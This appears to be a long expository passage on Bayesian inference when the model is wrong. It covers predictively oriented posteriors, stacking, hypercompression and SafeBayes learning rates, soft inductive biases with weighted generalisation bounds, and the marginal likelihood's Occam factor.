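The posterior collapses because its penalty scores each member separately and then averages the scores. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, average the members' predictions first and then score the result. With the log score, the two objectives are

$$\text{Bayes:}\quad \min_q\; -\frac1n\sum_i \int \log p_\theta(y_i)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)}{n},$$

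$$\text{PrO:}\quad \min_q\; -\frac1n\sum_i \log\!\int p_\theta(y_i)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)}{n}.$$

The two objectives differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. As data accumulate, the second approaches the KL divergence between the true process and the averaged prediction, up to a constant. Its minimum is therefore the best average of members, which is a single member only when averaging doesn't help. The *predictively oriented* (PrO) posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises this second objective. In the variance-4 example, it should settle towards a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 3, and its 95% predictive interval should then capture 95% of new readings.

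McLatchie and colleagues illustrated the method on the same normal model with variance 1, using 1,000 readings from each of four processes. They scored predictions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares simulated readings with real ones, instead of the log score. When the model was right, the PrO posterior behaved much like a conventional posterior built on the same score. The other three processes were two mixtures of normal distributions and a very heavy-tailed distribution. For these, the conventional posterior still concentrated on one mean, while the PrO posterior spread out and gave predictions that resembled the data.

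In one of the mixtures, 20% of readings come from a normal distribution centred on −2 and 80% from one centred on 2. Under the log score, the closest single member of the model has mean 1.2, which is the centre of neither group. It gives values below zero a probability of 12%, but their true probability is 21%. A distribution $q$ that puts 20% of its weight on the member with mean −2 and 80% on the member with mean 2 reproduces the process exactly.

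If the model is right, the PrO prediction is at most slightly worse than the conventional one, and any gap vanishes as data accumulate. If some average of the model's members predicts better than every single member, the PrO prediction is strictly better once the sample is large enough. If some average equals the true process, the PrO prediction converges to it. Otherwise, some divergence remains however much data accumulate, and the predictive intervals may be inaccurate. The guarantees assume independent observations, need extra technical conditions for the log score, and don't give the required sample size.

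McLatchie and colleagues also tested the PrO posterior on real data, predicting the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the regression can't represent, and the ordinary posterior's predictive intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%. The PrO posterior's intervals had much better coverage, and its predictions had a better log score on held-out data.

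### The price of a better average

Switching from a model to averages over its distributions is another way to reduce misfit by enlarging the set of candidates. The larger set could make estimation harder, but the KL term limits this by keeping $q$ near the prior. Without that term, the solution can be a few isolated spikes, which McLatchie and colleagues consider a poor description of uncertainty.

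When the model is right, the bound on the parameter's error also shrinks more slowly, like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. McLatchie and colleagues attribute this to the weight their proofs put on the data, which grows like $\sqrt n$, and not to the PrO method itself.

A more practical loss is sequential updating. The two posteriors satisfy

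$$\text{Bayes:}\; q(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i)\Big\}, \qquad \text{PrO:}\; q(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{\sum_i \frac{p_\theta(y_i)}{\int p_{\theta'}(y_i)\,q(\theta')\,d\theta'}\Big\}.$$

In the Bayesian formula, a new observation adds one term, and the analyst can discard the old data. In the PrO formula, $q$ appears on both sides. How much a member gains from fitting an observation depends on how well the other members already cover it, so a new observation changes every old term. Bissiri and colleagues required that using Monday's posterior as Tuesday's prior give the same answer as analysing both days' data together, and the PrO posterior does not meet this requirement.

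Because $q$ appears on both sides, the PrO posterior has no explicit density either, and standard sampling programs can't draw from it directly. The original method moves a cloud of interacting parameter values towards the solution, and it needs careful tuning. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, found a simpler approximation. They take $m$ copies of the parameter and sample them jointly from

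$$q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m) \propto \prod_{j=1}^m \pi(\theta_j)\;\left[\prod_{i=1}^n \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_{\theta_j}(y_i)\right]^m.$$

With one copy, this is Bayes' rule. As copies are added, it approaches the PrO posterior. Ordinary samplers can handle it, but it has $m$ times as many unknowns. White and colleagues point out another computational burden in engineering, where evaluating a model once may require solving differential equations. Estimating the averaged prediction takes many evaluations at each step, and the estimate is less stable than that of the usual objective.

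### Stacking

*Stacking* is an older way to choose an average for its predictions. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for combining the outputs of several prediction methods, and in 2018 Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari, Dan Simpson and Andrew Gelman extended it to Bayesian predictive distributions. The analyst fits $K$ models separately and chooses non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to one and maximise

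$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

where $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is model $k$'s prediction of observation $i$ from all the others. Leaving out the observation matters because a model that overfits would otherwise earn too much weight.

The usual Bayesian alternative, *model averaging*, weights each model by its posterior probability. It collapses onto one model for the same reason that the posterior collapses within a model. Suppose the candidates are the two normal distributions from the mixture above, centred on −2 and 2. Each reading typically multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by $e^{4.8}$, or about 120. After ten readings, model averaging usually gives the second candidate nearly all the weight, which results in an expected log score of −3.0 on new data. Stacking weights approach 0.2 and 0.8, which give a score of about −1.9.

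Stacking is easier to compute than the PrO posterior, but it only combines models that the analyst has already fitted, and each of those fits may have collapsed onto a single member of its model. The PrO posterior instead averages over all members of one model, under a prior. McLatchie and colleagues note that for some regression problems with a finite list of candidates, their objective without the KL term coincides with the best known procedure for combining predictors.

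### Keep the ordinary posterior or replace it?

Which posterior is more useful depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the variance-4 example, a million readings locate the mean to within about 0.002. The PrO posterior for $\theta$ still has a standard deviation of about 1.7, because it describes how widely the readings vary, not how well we know their mean. It is therefore useless for estimating the average effect of a drug. The ordinary posterior is centred in the right place, and only its width needs correcting.

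The PrO posterior is better suited to forecasting new cases from the same source. McLatchie and colleagues also argue that a posterior that doesn't collapse is closer to scientific practice, since physicists don't become surer of a theory that contradicts their measurements just because they collect more of the same measurements. This is a reasonable description of how scientists treat a failing theory, but the PrO posterior's lasting spread doesn't show what is wrong with the model.

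Their analysis of 5,988 golf putts shows the difficulty. They modelled the chance of success as a logistic (S-shaped) function of distance, and the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. They suggest that the data may contain two groups of professional golfers. But each putt either goes in or misses, so the data determine only the overall success rate at each distance. Two groups with different logistic curves would produce the same data as one group whose success rate follows some other curve, so we can't tell from the two peaks which explanation is right.

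When the analyst can see what is wrong, improving the model is usually the better remedy. Making the variance a second unknown parameter removes the misfit in the normal example, and with 120 readings the remaining divergence is about 0.01 instead of 0.81. The ordinary posterior then has the right width, predicts well and can still be updated sequentially. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, but warns that it can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex models may be wrong.

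Focusing on prediction does not guarantee well-calibrated uncertainty either. In *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, Frazier and Wang (2026) study *predictive Bayes*, a different method with a similar name. The method uses a forecasting rule to simulate future observations, computes the quantity of interest from the completed data set, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. They prove that its intervals can contain the true value anywhere from almost never to always, depending on the forecasting rule. In the variance-4 example, a rule that simulates each new reading with variance 1 around the running average gives the mean a variance of about $1/n$, so its 95% intervals again contain the true mean only 67% of the time.

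## Can misfit itself cause overfitting?

When inputs are random, any signal the model leaves out acts like extra noise, so misfit can raise the estimation error a little. A stronger effect can occur when the model has the right curve and only its noise assumption is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data on which a false noise assumption made Bayesian regression overfit badly, even though a very simple candidate model gave the best predictions. They published a shorter, revised version under the same title in 2017.

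### The experiment

The simulation tosses a fair coin for each observation. On heads, it draws $x$ uniformly from −1 to 1 and sets $y$ to Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, it records the point $(0,0)$ with no noise. The true curve is therefore a flat line at zero, and about half the observations lie exactly on it.

The candidates are polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, with a prior that favours low degrees. The analyst assumes that the unknown noise variance is the same at every $x$, and this assumption is the only misfit. If the noisy points have variance $\sigma_0^2$, the candidate closest to the true distribution is the flat line with noise variance $\sigma_0^2/2$. It belongs to the degree-0 model and gives the best possible predictions under squared error.

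The error-free readings made the fit worse, though one would expect them to help. With 100 observations, about 50 of them at $(0,0)$, the posterior's average curve followed the noise in the other half. It overfitted less than plain least squares but still predicted poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen dropped the points at $(0,0)$, the same method fitted the remaining noisy points well. It also did very well in a control where every point had the same noise variance.

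Their main experiment has up to 50 independent Gaussian inputs, of which only the first four affect the outcome, and its results are averaged over 30 runs. As before, half the observations have every input and the outcome equal to zero. The noise variance is 1/20 for the other half and 1/40 for every observation in the control, so the average noise variance is the same in both.

Until about 100 observations, standard Bayes had about three times the squared error of the best candidate. It gave most weight to models with too many inputs and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with much more data, and raising the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 delayed the recovery. In the control, where the noise assumption was true, the extra inputs made almost no difference. This difference between the two conditions is good evidence that the misfit caused the overfitting.

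The simulations don't prove the "inconsistency" in the paper's title. With a finite list of candidates, the posterior eventually settles on the closest one. This takes longer as the list grows, so Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never happen with an infinite list, but they say they haven't proved this. In 2004, Grünwald and John Langford proved a result of that kind for a more artificial classification problem.

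### Why the exact points favour complex models

Part of the failure is visible in the likelihood alone. Take the version with independent inputs, and suppose for simplicity that the analyst knows the intercept is zero. At the exact points every input is zero, so the slopes have no effect on the fit there. The sum of squared residuals, $S$, comes entirely from the $n/2$ noisy points. Maximising the Gaussian likelihood over the common noise variance gives

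$$\log L = -\frac{n}{2}\log S + \text{constant}.$$

Deleting the exact points leaves $n/2$ observations and lowers the factor in front of $\log S$ to $n/4$. The exact points therefore double the gain in log-likelihood from any reduction in $S$, including reductions that come from fitting noise. They do so because a lower noise estimate raises the density of every exact point.

For example, with 100 observations, 40 useless slopes cut $S$ to about a fifth of its size, which raises the log-likelihood by about 80. The gain would be about 40 without the exact points, and about 26 with 100 equally noisy points.

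The usual penalties don't allow for this. AIC and BIC, two standard scores, subtract a penalty for each coefficient from the maximised log-likelihood. For these 40 slopes, AIC with the small-sample correction that Grünwald and van Ommen used has a penalty of about 70, so using it would select the model with the slopes. BIC's penalty is 92, so using it would leave them out. But with 45 slopes, BIC would also select the larger model, because the gain in log-likelihood is over 110 and the penalty is only 104.

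In the simulations, AIC did about as badly as standard Bayes and recovered less well. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right model, while leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing models that were too large. The squared error of all these methods rose before it fell. Grünwald and van Ommen report these comparisons only for the data with exact points, so it isn't clear how much of cross-validation's trouble comes from misfit.

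### Hypercompression

A Bayesian analysis averages predictions over many sets of slopes, which brings in a second effect. At the exact points, every set gives the same prediction, because any slope times zero is zero. At the noisy points, the predictions differ, which widens the average. The averaged prediction therefore has little spread where the data have none and a lot of spread where the data are noisy. No single set of slopes can do this, because each comes with one noise level for all points.

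Some round numbers show the consequences. Suppose the true noise variance is 1 at the noisy points, and the posterior has settled on members with noise variance 0.1. Suppose also that disagreement among their slopes adds a variance of 0.9 at the noisy points, and that the average curve is off by 0.5 in mean square there. (A positive log score just means a density above 1.)

| Prediction | Log score, exact points | Log score, noisy points | Average log score | Average squared error |
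|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest member (flat line, variance 0.5) | −0.57 | −1.57 | −1.07 | 0.50 |
| Posterior average | 0.23 | −1.67 | −0.72 | 0.75 |
| One member drawn from the posterior | 0.23 | −11.77 | −5.77 | 1.20 |

The posterior average has the best log score but a worse squared error than the flat line, and the individual members do very badly on both. In information theory, a better log score means that a code needs fewer bits to store the data. Here the averaged prediction compresses the data better than any member of the model could, which Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*.

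The result looks paradoxical because, among single members with the same noise level, a better expected log score means a smaller expected squared error. This doesn't hold for averages of members, because their spread can vary with the input.

Hypercompression explains how a posterior can fail without producing poor log scores. Andrew Barron showed in 1998 that when a Bayesian predicts independent observations one after another, the average log loss exceeds that of the model's closest member by at most about $(\log n)/n$, even if the model is wrong. A posterior can meet this bound by concentrating near the closest member, but also by spreading over poor members whose averaged prediction scores well, as happens here.

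The size of the effect is a sign of misfit. If a parameter value is drawn from the prior and the data come from the member with that value, the averaged prediction beats that member by at least $K$ units of total log score with probability at most $e^{-K}$. This is because the ratio of their two densities averages at most 1, so it can't often be large. In one run of the main experiment, the averaged prediction was about 30 units ahead of the best member after about 90 observations. Under the model and prior, the chance of this is less than one in ten trillion.

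This is overfitting by squared error, because the average curve follows noise. By log score, however, the posterior average is closer to the true process than any single member is, so it gives an analyst better probabilities for new data. The bends in the average curve don't help the log score either. With a flat average curve, the posterior average in the table would score −0.59 instead of −0.72.

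Hypercompression requires that some average of the members be closer to the truth than the closest member. Grünwald and van Ommen call misfit of this sort "bad", and misfit where averaging can't help "benign". Bad misfit isn't always harmful. The earlier normal model, which assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, has bad misfit, but its posterior still settles on the right mean because a model with only one unknown has few ways to fit the noise.

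### Weakening the likelihood

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less weight. The *generalised posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i)^\eta.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and setting $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged. Several researchers had independently proposed such updates since 1990, and in 2011 Grünwald suggested them as a remedy for misfit.

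In the likelihood calculation above, a rate of one half turns the factor $n/2$ back into $n/4$, so the relative support for different slopes is the same as if the analyst had deleted the exact points. The rate also determines the penalty in ridge regression. If the prior gives each coefficient the same variance as the noise, the generalised posterior mean is the ridge estimate with penalty $1/\eta$, so a rate of $\eta = 0.25$ gives a penalty of 4.

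There is also a more general argument that a small enough rate works.

1. Replace each member $p_\theta$ by a reweighted version of the true process,
$$g_\theta(y) = p^*(y)\left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\theta^*}(y)}\right)^{\eta},$$
where $\theta^*$ is the closest member.
2. At $\theta = \theta^*$ the ratio is 1, so $g_{\theta^*}$ is the true process. The new model has no misfit.
3. Apply ordinary Bayes' rule to the new model. The factors $p^*$ and $p_{\theta^*}$ don't depend on $\theta$, so they cancel and leave the generalised posterior.
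4. If every $g_\theta$ has a total probability of at most 1, it is a legitimate distribution (any shortfall can go to an outcome that never happens). The standard results for correct models then apply, and the posterior concentrates on $\theta^*$.

The analyst can't construct this new model, because it contains the unknown $p^*$. It is only a device for the proof.

For the normal model with assumed variance 1 and true variance 4, the largest rate that meets the condition in step 4 is $\eta = 1/4$. If a member's mean is a distance $d$ from the right one, the total probability of $g_\theta$ is $\exp\{\tfrac12\eta d^2(4\eta - 1)\}$, which is at most 1 when $\eta \le 1/4$. At $\eta = 1/4$ the posterior variance of the mean is $4/n$, the value needed for its credible interval to be correct.

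In the regression problem, a rate that works for every member may not exist, because members with tiny noise variance give the exact points enormous density. Grünwald and van Ommen say that the argument still holds in that case with some modifications. Lowering the rate also loosens the bound on the posterior's error, which grows in proportion to $1/\eta$.

### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

The right rate depends on the true process, so the analyst has to estimate it. Hypercompression gives rates near 1 excellent log scores for their averaged predictions, so choosing the $\eta$ with the best such score fails here. This applies both to the obvious Bayesian method, which predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and to cross-validation.

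Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm changes the order of two operations. It scores each member separately and then averages the scores:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_\eta \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_i)\big].$$

In the table, this change would replace the posterior average's score of −0.72 with −5.77. A rate can score well only if most of the posterior's weight is on members that predict well individually. The PrO posterior instead uses the score of the average.

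The program tries a grid of rates, which in the main experiment were the 25 values $1, 2^{-1/3}, 2^{-2/3}$ and so on down to $2^{-8}$. For each rate it goes through the data in order, computes the generalised posterior from the observations so far and scores the next observation. With 100 observations, it computes 2,500 posteriors. A second version scores the single member of the model at the posterior mean, which also rules out hypercompression.

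In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4, and the fitted curve was close to flat. In the main experiment it soon settled on the right number of inputs, and raising the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach a given squared error, as expected if half of them carry almost no information. When the noise assumption was true, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

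In ridge regression with all 50 inputs, standard Bayes again failed on the data with exact points, but SafeBayes unexpectedly had the smaller squared error in the control too. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this to the prior, whose variance for the coefficients was about 1,000 times too large. When they instead drew the true coefficients from the prior, standard Bayes was at least as good as SafeBayes, though the difference was small. A low learning rate can therefore compensate for a prior that is too wide as well as for a wrong model.

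The learning rate SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even if that order means nothing. The original proof that SafeBayes finds the closest member requires a limit on how much more probable one member can make an observation than another can, and Gaussian regression has no such limit. The proof also covers an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not the final posterior. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen call relying on SafeBayes beyond these conditions "a leap of faith".

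### How common is the problem?

Grünwald and van Ommen call their extreme design, in which half of the data points are identical and exact, "evilly chosen", so they also tried milder versions. When only a quarter of the points were exact, standard Bayes still had trouble, but its errors were smaller and it recovered sooner. When they replaced the exact points with points whose inputs and noise were a fifth of the usual size, the problem was smaller than in the original design but larger than with a quarter of the points exact. When the true coefficients were ten times as large, all methods found the right model shortly after 50 observations.

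The prior also matters. One commonly recommended regression prior, which is wider for larger models, protected standard Bayes from overfitting when half the points were exact. When three quarters were exact, the squared error of standard Bayes was about 20 times larger than before, while SafeBayes still worked.

A follow-up by de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, tested whether a prior that strongly favours small coefficients would be enough. The Bayesian lasso, which uses such a prior, succeeded on the original design but failed when the inputs were sine and cosine waves. With 50 observations it fitted the noise, even though the flat line was both the closest member and the one the prior favoured most. Its predictive variance was small near the data points and large between them. At a learning rate of 0.25, the variance was nearly constant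 and the fit was good.

They also proved that a suitable rate above zero exists for a broad family of regressions, including logistic regression, if large outcomes are exponentially rare and the parameters are bounded.

There is less evidence from real data. De Heide found the same pattern in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution readings from London, where the noise appears to be uneven. In an earlier test by a student at Leiden, standard Bayes did somewhat better on most data sets than a variant of SafeBayes. That variant also did poorly on the simulated data, so the test is weak evidence about SafeBayes itself. These few cases suggest that the problem can occur in practice, but they don't show how often.

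In many regressions, the learning rate has little effect on the fitted curve. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested SafeBayes and several alternatives on linear regressions with false noise assumptions. The choice of method mostly changed the spread of the posterior and made little difference to the mean squared error of the coefficients. This may be because the rate affects the ridge estimate only through the penalty $1/\eta$, which matters little when there are plenty of data for each coefficient. Grünwald and van Ommen found failures in regressions with dozens of coefficients and few informative observations, where the strength of the prior therefore made a large difference.

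Most other methods for setting the rate aim for that spread. Jewson lists rules that match the information expected from an experiment, the results of resampling, or the coverage of credible intervals. A single rate generally can't give every parameter the right variance, because the sandwich formula may require a wider posterior for one coefficient and a narrower one for another.

### Change the learning rate or change the model?

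A plot of these data would show that half the points sit at $(0,0)$. The analyst could then remove the misfit by letting the noise variance depend on the input, and use ordinary Bayes' rule again. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that building a better model is often the right response. They recommend a lower rate for models that are clearly wrong in some respects but contain a good predictor, such as a spam filter based on logistic regression. They also worry about uneven noise that is harder to spot, which seems more realistic than half the data falling on one point.

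Simpler repairs also work for this example. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value prevents the failure, because the averaged prediction then can't become narrow at the exact points. Choosing the learning rate by leave-one-out cross-validation on squared error also gave good curves, though this method can't reliably detect an overconfident analysis.

The best learning rate depends on what the predictions are for. For data compression and other uses where only the log score matters, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes, even when hypercompression occurs. For squared error they recommend a lower rate. Neither is enough to minimise absolute error, because the best prediction is then the median of the outcomes. A Gaussian regression estimates their mean, which can be far from the median when the noise is skewed. The analyst has to replace the log score in the update with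 the absolute error, and then choose a learning rate for the new update.

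## Can a preference for simple answers replace a limit on complexity?

Lowering the learning rate weakens the data's influence on every part of a model equally. An analyst can instead choose a prior or penalty that disfavors some members of the model more than others. The model can then be very wide, which keeps misfit small, while inference settles on a complicated member only if the data strongly support it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*, in contrast to a *restriction bias*, which rules members out altogether. A soft bias can often replace a limit on size, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as simple and how strong the preference should be.

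Ridge regression is a soft bias that penalises every term equally. In the earlier example of a quartic fitted to twelve points, its best excess error was 0.352, against 0.330 for the plain quadratic. If the penalty on the term of degree $j$ is $j^2$ instead, the fit multiplies the four least-squares coefficients by $n/(n+j^2)$, which is 0.92, 0.75, 0.57 and 0.43 with twelve points, and the excess error falls to 0.286. With 120 points the same penalty gives 0.039, slightly better than the unpenalised quartic's 0.042, so the analyst didn't have to change the model or the penalty as the sample grew.

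### Wilson's polynomial experiment

Wilson tested this idea on data from three functions: a polynomial of degree 2, a polynomial of degree 15 and the wave $\cos(3\pi x/2)$. For each function, Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with the penalty

$$\sum_j 0.01^2\, j^2\, w_j^2,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The training sets had between 10 and 100 points, with inputs from a standard normal distribution. At each size Wilson generated the data 100 times and measured the root-mean-square error on 100 test points.

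The penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the quadratic and the unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 for all three functions at every sample size. It was competitive with the quadratic on small samples and with the unpenalised polynomial on large ones.

The quadratic can't represent the other two functions, so more data can't remove its error on them. The unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients, so infinitely many curves fit 10 training points perfectly, and even 20 points determine some coefficients very poorly. Powers of $x$ overlap heavily, so the data only weakly constrain some combinations of coefficients. The penalty multiplies $w_{15}^2$ by only 0.0225, but it is probably enough to keep those combinations small while barely affecting the rest.

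The experiment covers only three functions of a single input, and Wilson gives no reason for choosing 0.01. But it uses the same strength for all three functions, which makes it better evidence than an earlier version in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), which Wilson co-wrote. In that version, one penalised high-degree polynomial also worked at every sample size, but the penalty was 0.01 for a cosine and a parabola and 0.001 for a polynomial of degree 10. The preference for simplicity was therefore weaker for the most complicated target, and an analyst with real data couldn't have known to weaken it.

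Soft biases can also replace other kinds of restriction. For example, a molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, and a designer can either build that symmetry into a network or only encourage it. Wilson reports that encouraging the symmetry often worked as well as building it in when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was only approximate.

### A bound that depends on prior weight

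The earlier bound from learning theory allowed a gap between sample error and new error that grew with the number of candidate rules. Wilson uses a weighted version, the *countable-hypothesis bound*. The analyst lists the candidate prediction rules $h$, of which there may be infinitely many, and gives each one a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. The weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

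$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

As before, $R(h)$ is the rule's average loss on new data, and $\hat R_n(h)$ is its average loss on the $n$ independent observations in the sample. The difference between the largest and smallest possible loss is $\Delta$, and the accepted risk that the statement fails is $\delta$. The proof takes three steps.

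1. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the expected loss exceeds the sample loss by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2nt^2/\Delta^2)$.
2. Give each rule its own $t$, so that this probability equals $P(h)\,\delta$. Solving for $t$ gives the square-root term.
3. The chance that at least one rule exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $\delta$. The bound therefore also covers a rule that the analyst picks after seeing the data.

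An invented example shows what the allowance depends on. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, with 1,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$. A small model has 1,000 rules with equal weights. A large model has one favoured rule with weight 0.25 and a billion others that share the remaining 0.75.

| Model | Rule chosen | Prior weight | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | 0.001 | 0.070 |
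| Large | The favoured rule | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| Large | Any other rule | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.110 |

The large model has a million times as many rules, but its favoured rule has the smallest allowance. Adding another billion rules wouldn't change that allowance as long as the favoured rule kept its weight. One of the other rules has a better bound only if its sample error is at least 0.063 lower than the favoured rule's.

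One way to set the weights is by description length. If a computer needs $b$ bits to store a rule, the rule gets a weight of about $2^{-b}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Wilson applies this to neural networks by measuring the size of the network's compressed file, and cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters.

Under these weights, the best rule depends on the sample size even though the model doesn't. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes neural-network training in the same way, with learners moving to a more complex solution when it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the description of the solution. If a rule takes 50 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per observation in encoding the data, it becomes the better choice after 500 observations.

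### What counts as simple?

The bound holds for any weights the analyst sets in advance, whether or not they favor simple rules, so a very complicated rule with weight 0.25 would also have an allowance of 0.047.

There is also no neutral way to rank single rules by simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a rule's description length depends on the language used to describe it, and that counting parameters has the same problem. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, but varying $\alpha$ can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor favours simple answers under some measure of description length.

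Wilson replies that the choice of language matters little, because a program that translates one language into another would typically be at most a few kilobytes long. But his argument works only for large data sets. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, which adds about 5,500 to $\log(1/P(h))$. With ten million observations, that alone gives an allowance of 0.017. With 1,000 observations it gives 1.7, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

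Preferring simple rules doesn't require believing that the world is simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, makes this argument for an older method, *structural risk minimisation*. The analyst groups the rules into increasingly flexible classes and picks the rule with the smallest sum of sample error and a penalty that grows with the flexibility of its class. Sterkenburg justifies the penalty by its guarantee that the chosen rule's sample error will probably be close to its error on new data. If the truth is complicated, the guarantee still holds, but the chosen rule may predict badly. The analyst would then probably see a large sample error and know that something was wrong.

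### The marginal likelihood

Bayesians often compare models by the *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence,

$$p(y \mid M) = \int p_\theta(y)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. It is the probability, or density, that the model and its prior together gave to the data in advance. Over all possible data sets these probabilities add up to 1, so a model that can produce many different data sets usually gives less probability to each one.

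Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* approximates this penalty for a model with $k$ parameters. In the form that Bekkers, in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces,

$$\log p(y\mid M) \approx \log p_{\hat\theta}(y) + k\,\log\frac{\text{posterior width}}{\text{prior width}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the peak of the posterior. The second term is negative because the data narrow the range of plausible values. The physicist David MacKay called the corresponding multiplier the *Occam factor*, as he explained to Andrew Gelman in the blog exchange *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011).

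A single coefficient is enough to show how much the penalty depends on the prior. Take twelve points with noise variance 1, and a term at right angles to the others whose mean square is one. Its least-squares coefficient is 0.5, with a standard error $s$ of 0.29. If the prior for the coefficient is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, adding the term multiplies the marginal likelihood by

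$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}}}_{\text{Occam factor}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\exp\left\{\frac{0.5^2}{2}\left(\frac1{s^2}-\frac{1}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)\right\}}_{\text{gain in fit}}.$$

| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | Occam factor | Gain in fit | Product | Posterior mean of coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.009 | 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

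The data slightly favour including the term under the narrowest prior, but they favour leaving it out by 25 to 1 under the widest, which is like the diffuse prior in Betancourt's example.

### Why Bishop found a peak and Rasmussen and Ghahramani didn't

Bishop's approximation suggests that the marginal likelihood should be highest for a model of intermediate size. His textbook illustrates this with polynomials fitted to points from a sine curve, where an intermediate degree has the highest marginal likelihood. The prior in this example gives every coefficient the same spread, regardless of the term's degree, and Wilson calls the result "simply an artifact of a bad prior".

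In *Occam's Razor* (2000), Rasmussen and Ghahramani had already shown how much the prior matters. They generated 24 noisy points from a step function that jumps from −1 to 1 and fitted sums of sine and cosine waves up to order $D$. No finite sum of waves can produce a step, so every model was misfit. When all the waves had the same prior spread, the marginal likelihood peaked at about $D=6$ and fell for larger models. The order-6 model also confidently predicted a dip in a gap between the points, where the true function was flat.

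Rasmussen and Ghahramani then made the prior variance of each wave proportional to $1/d^3$, where $d$ is its order. The marginal likelihood now rose until the model was flexible enough and then stayed level, and adding more waves hardly changed the predictions. The level curve gave no reason to choose between a large model and a very large one, although Wilson describes this result as the marginal likelihood favouring larger models.

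The difference follows from the formula for a single coefficient. Suppose an added term is useless and its estimate is one standard error from zero, which is typical. With twelve points and a prior variance of 1, adding the term multiplies the marginal likelihood by 0.44. Ten such terms reduce it to less than a three-thousandth of its original value. But if the prior variance of term $j$ is $1/j^3$, all the terms from the fifth onwards, however many there are, together reduce the marginal likelihood by only about 0.3%. This prior keeps their coefficients close to zero, so they barely widen the range of data sets that the model can produce.

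A score that only counts parameters can't reflect this. BIC subtracts $\tfrac12\log n$ per coefficient from the log-likelihood, which for twelve points multiplies the likelihood by 0.29 per coefficient, whatever the prior. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, derive BIC from the marginal likelihood by treating the prior's contribution as roughly constant. They stress that the prior on the parameters determines the behaviour of large models, but also write that the marginal likelihood always favours models with fewer dimensions. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's flat curve is a counterexample to the second claim.

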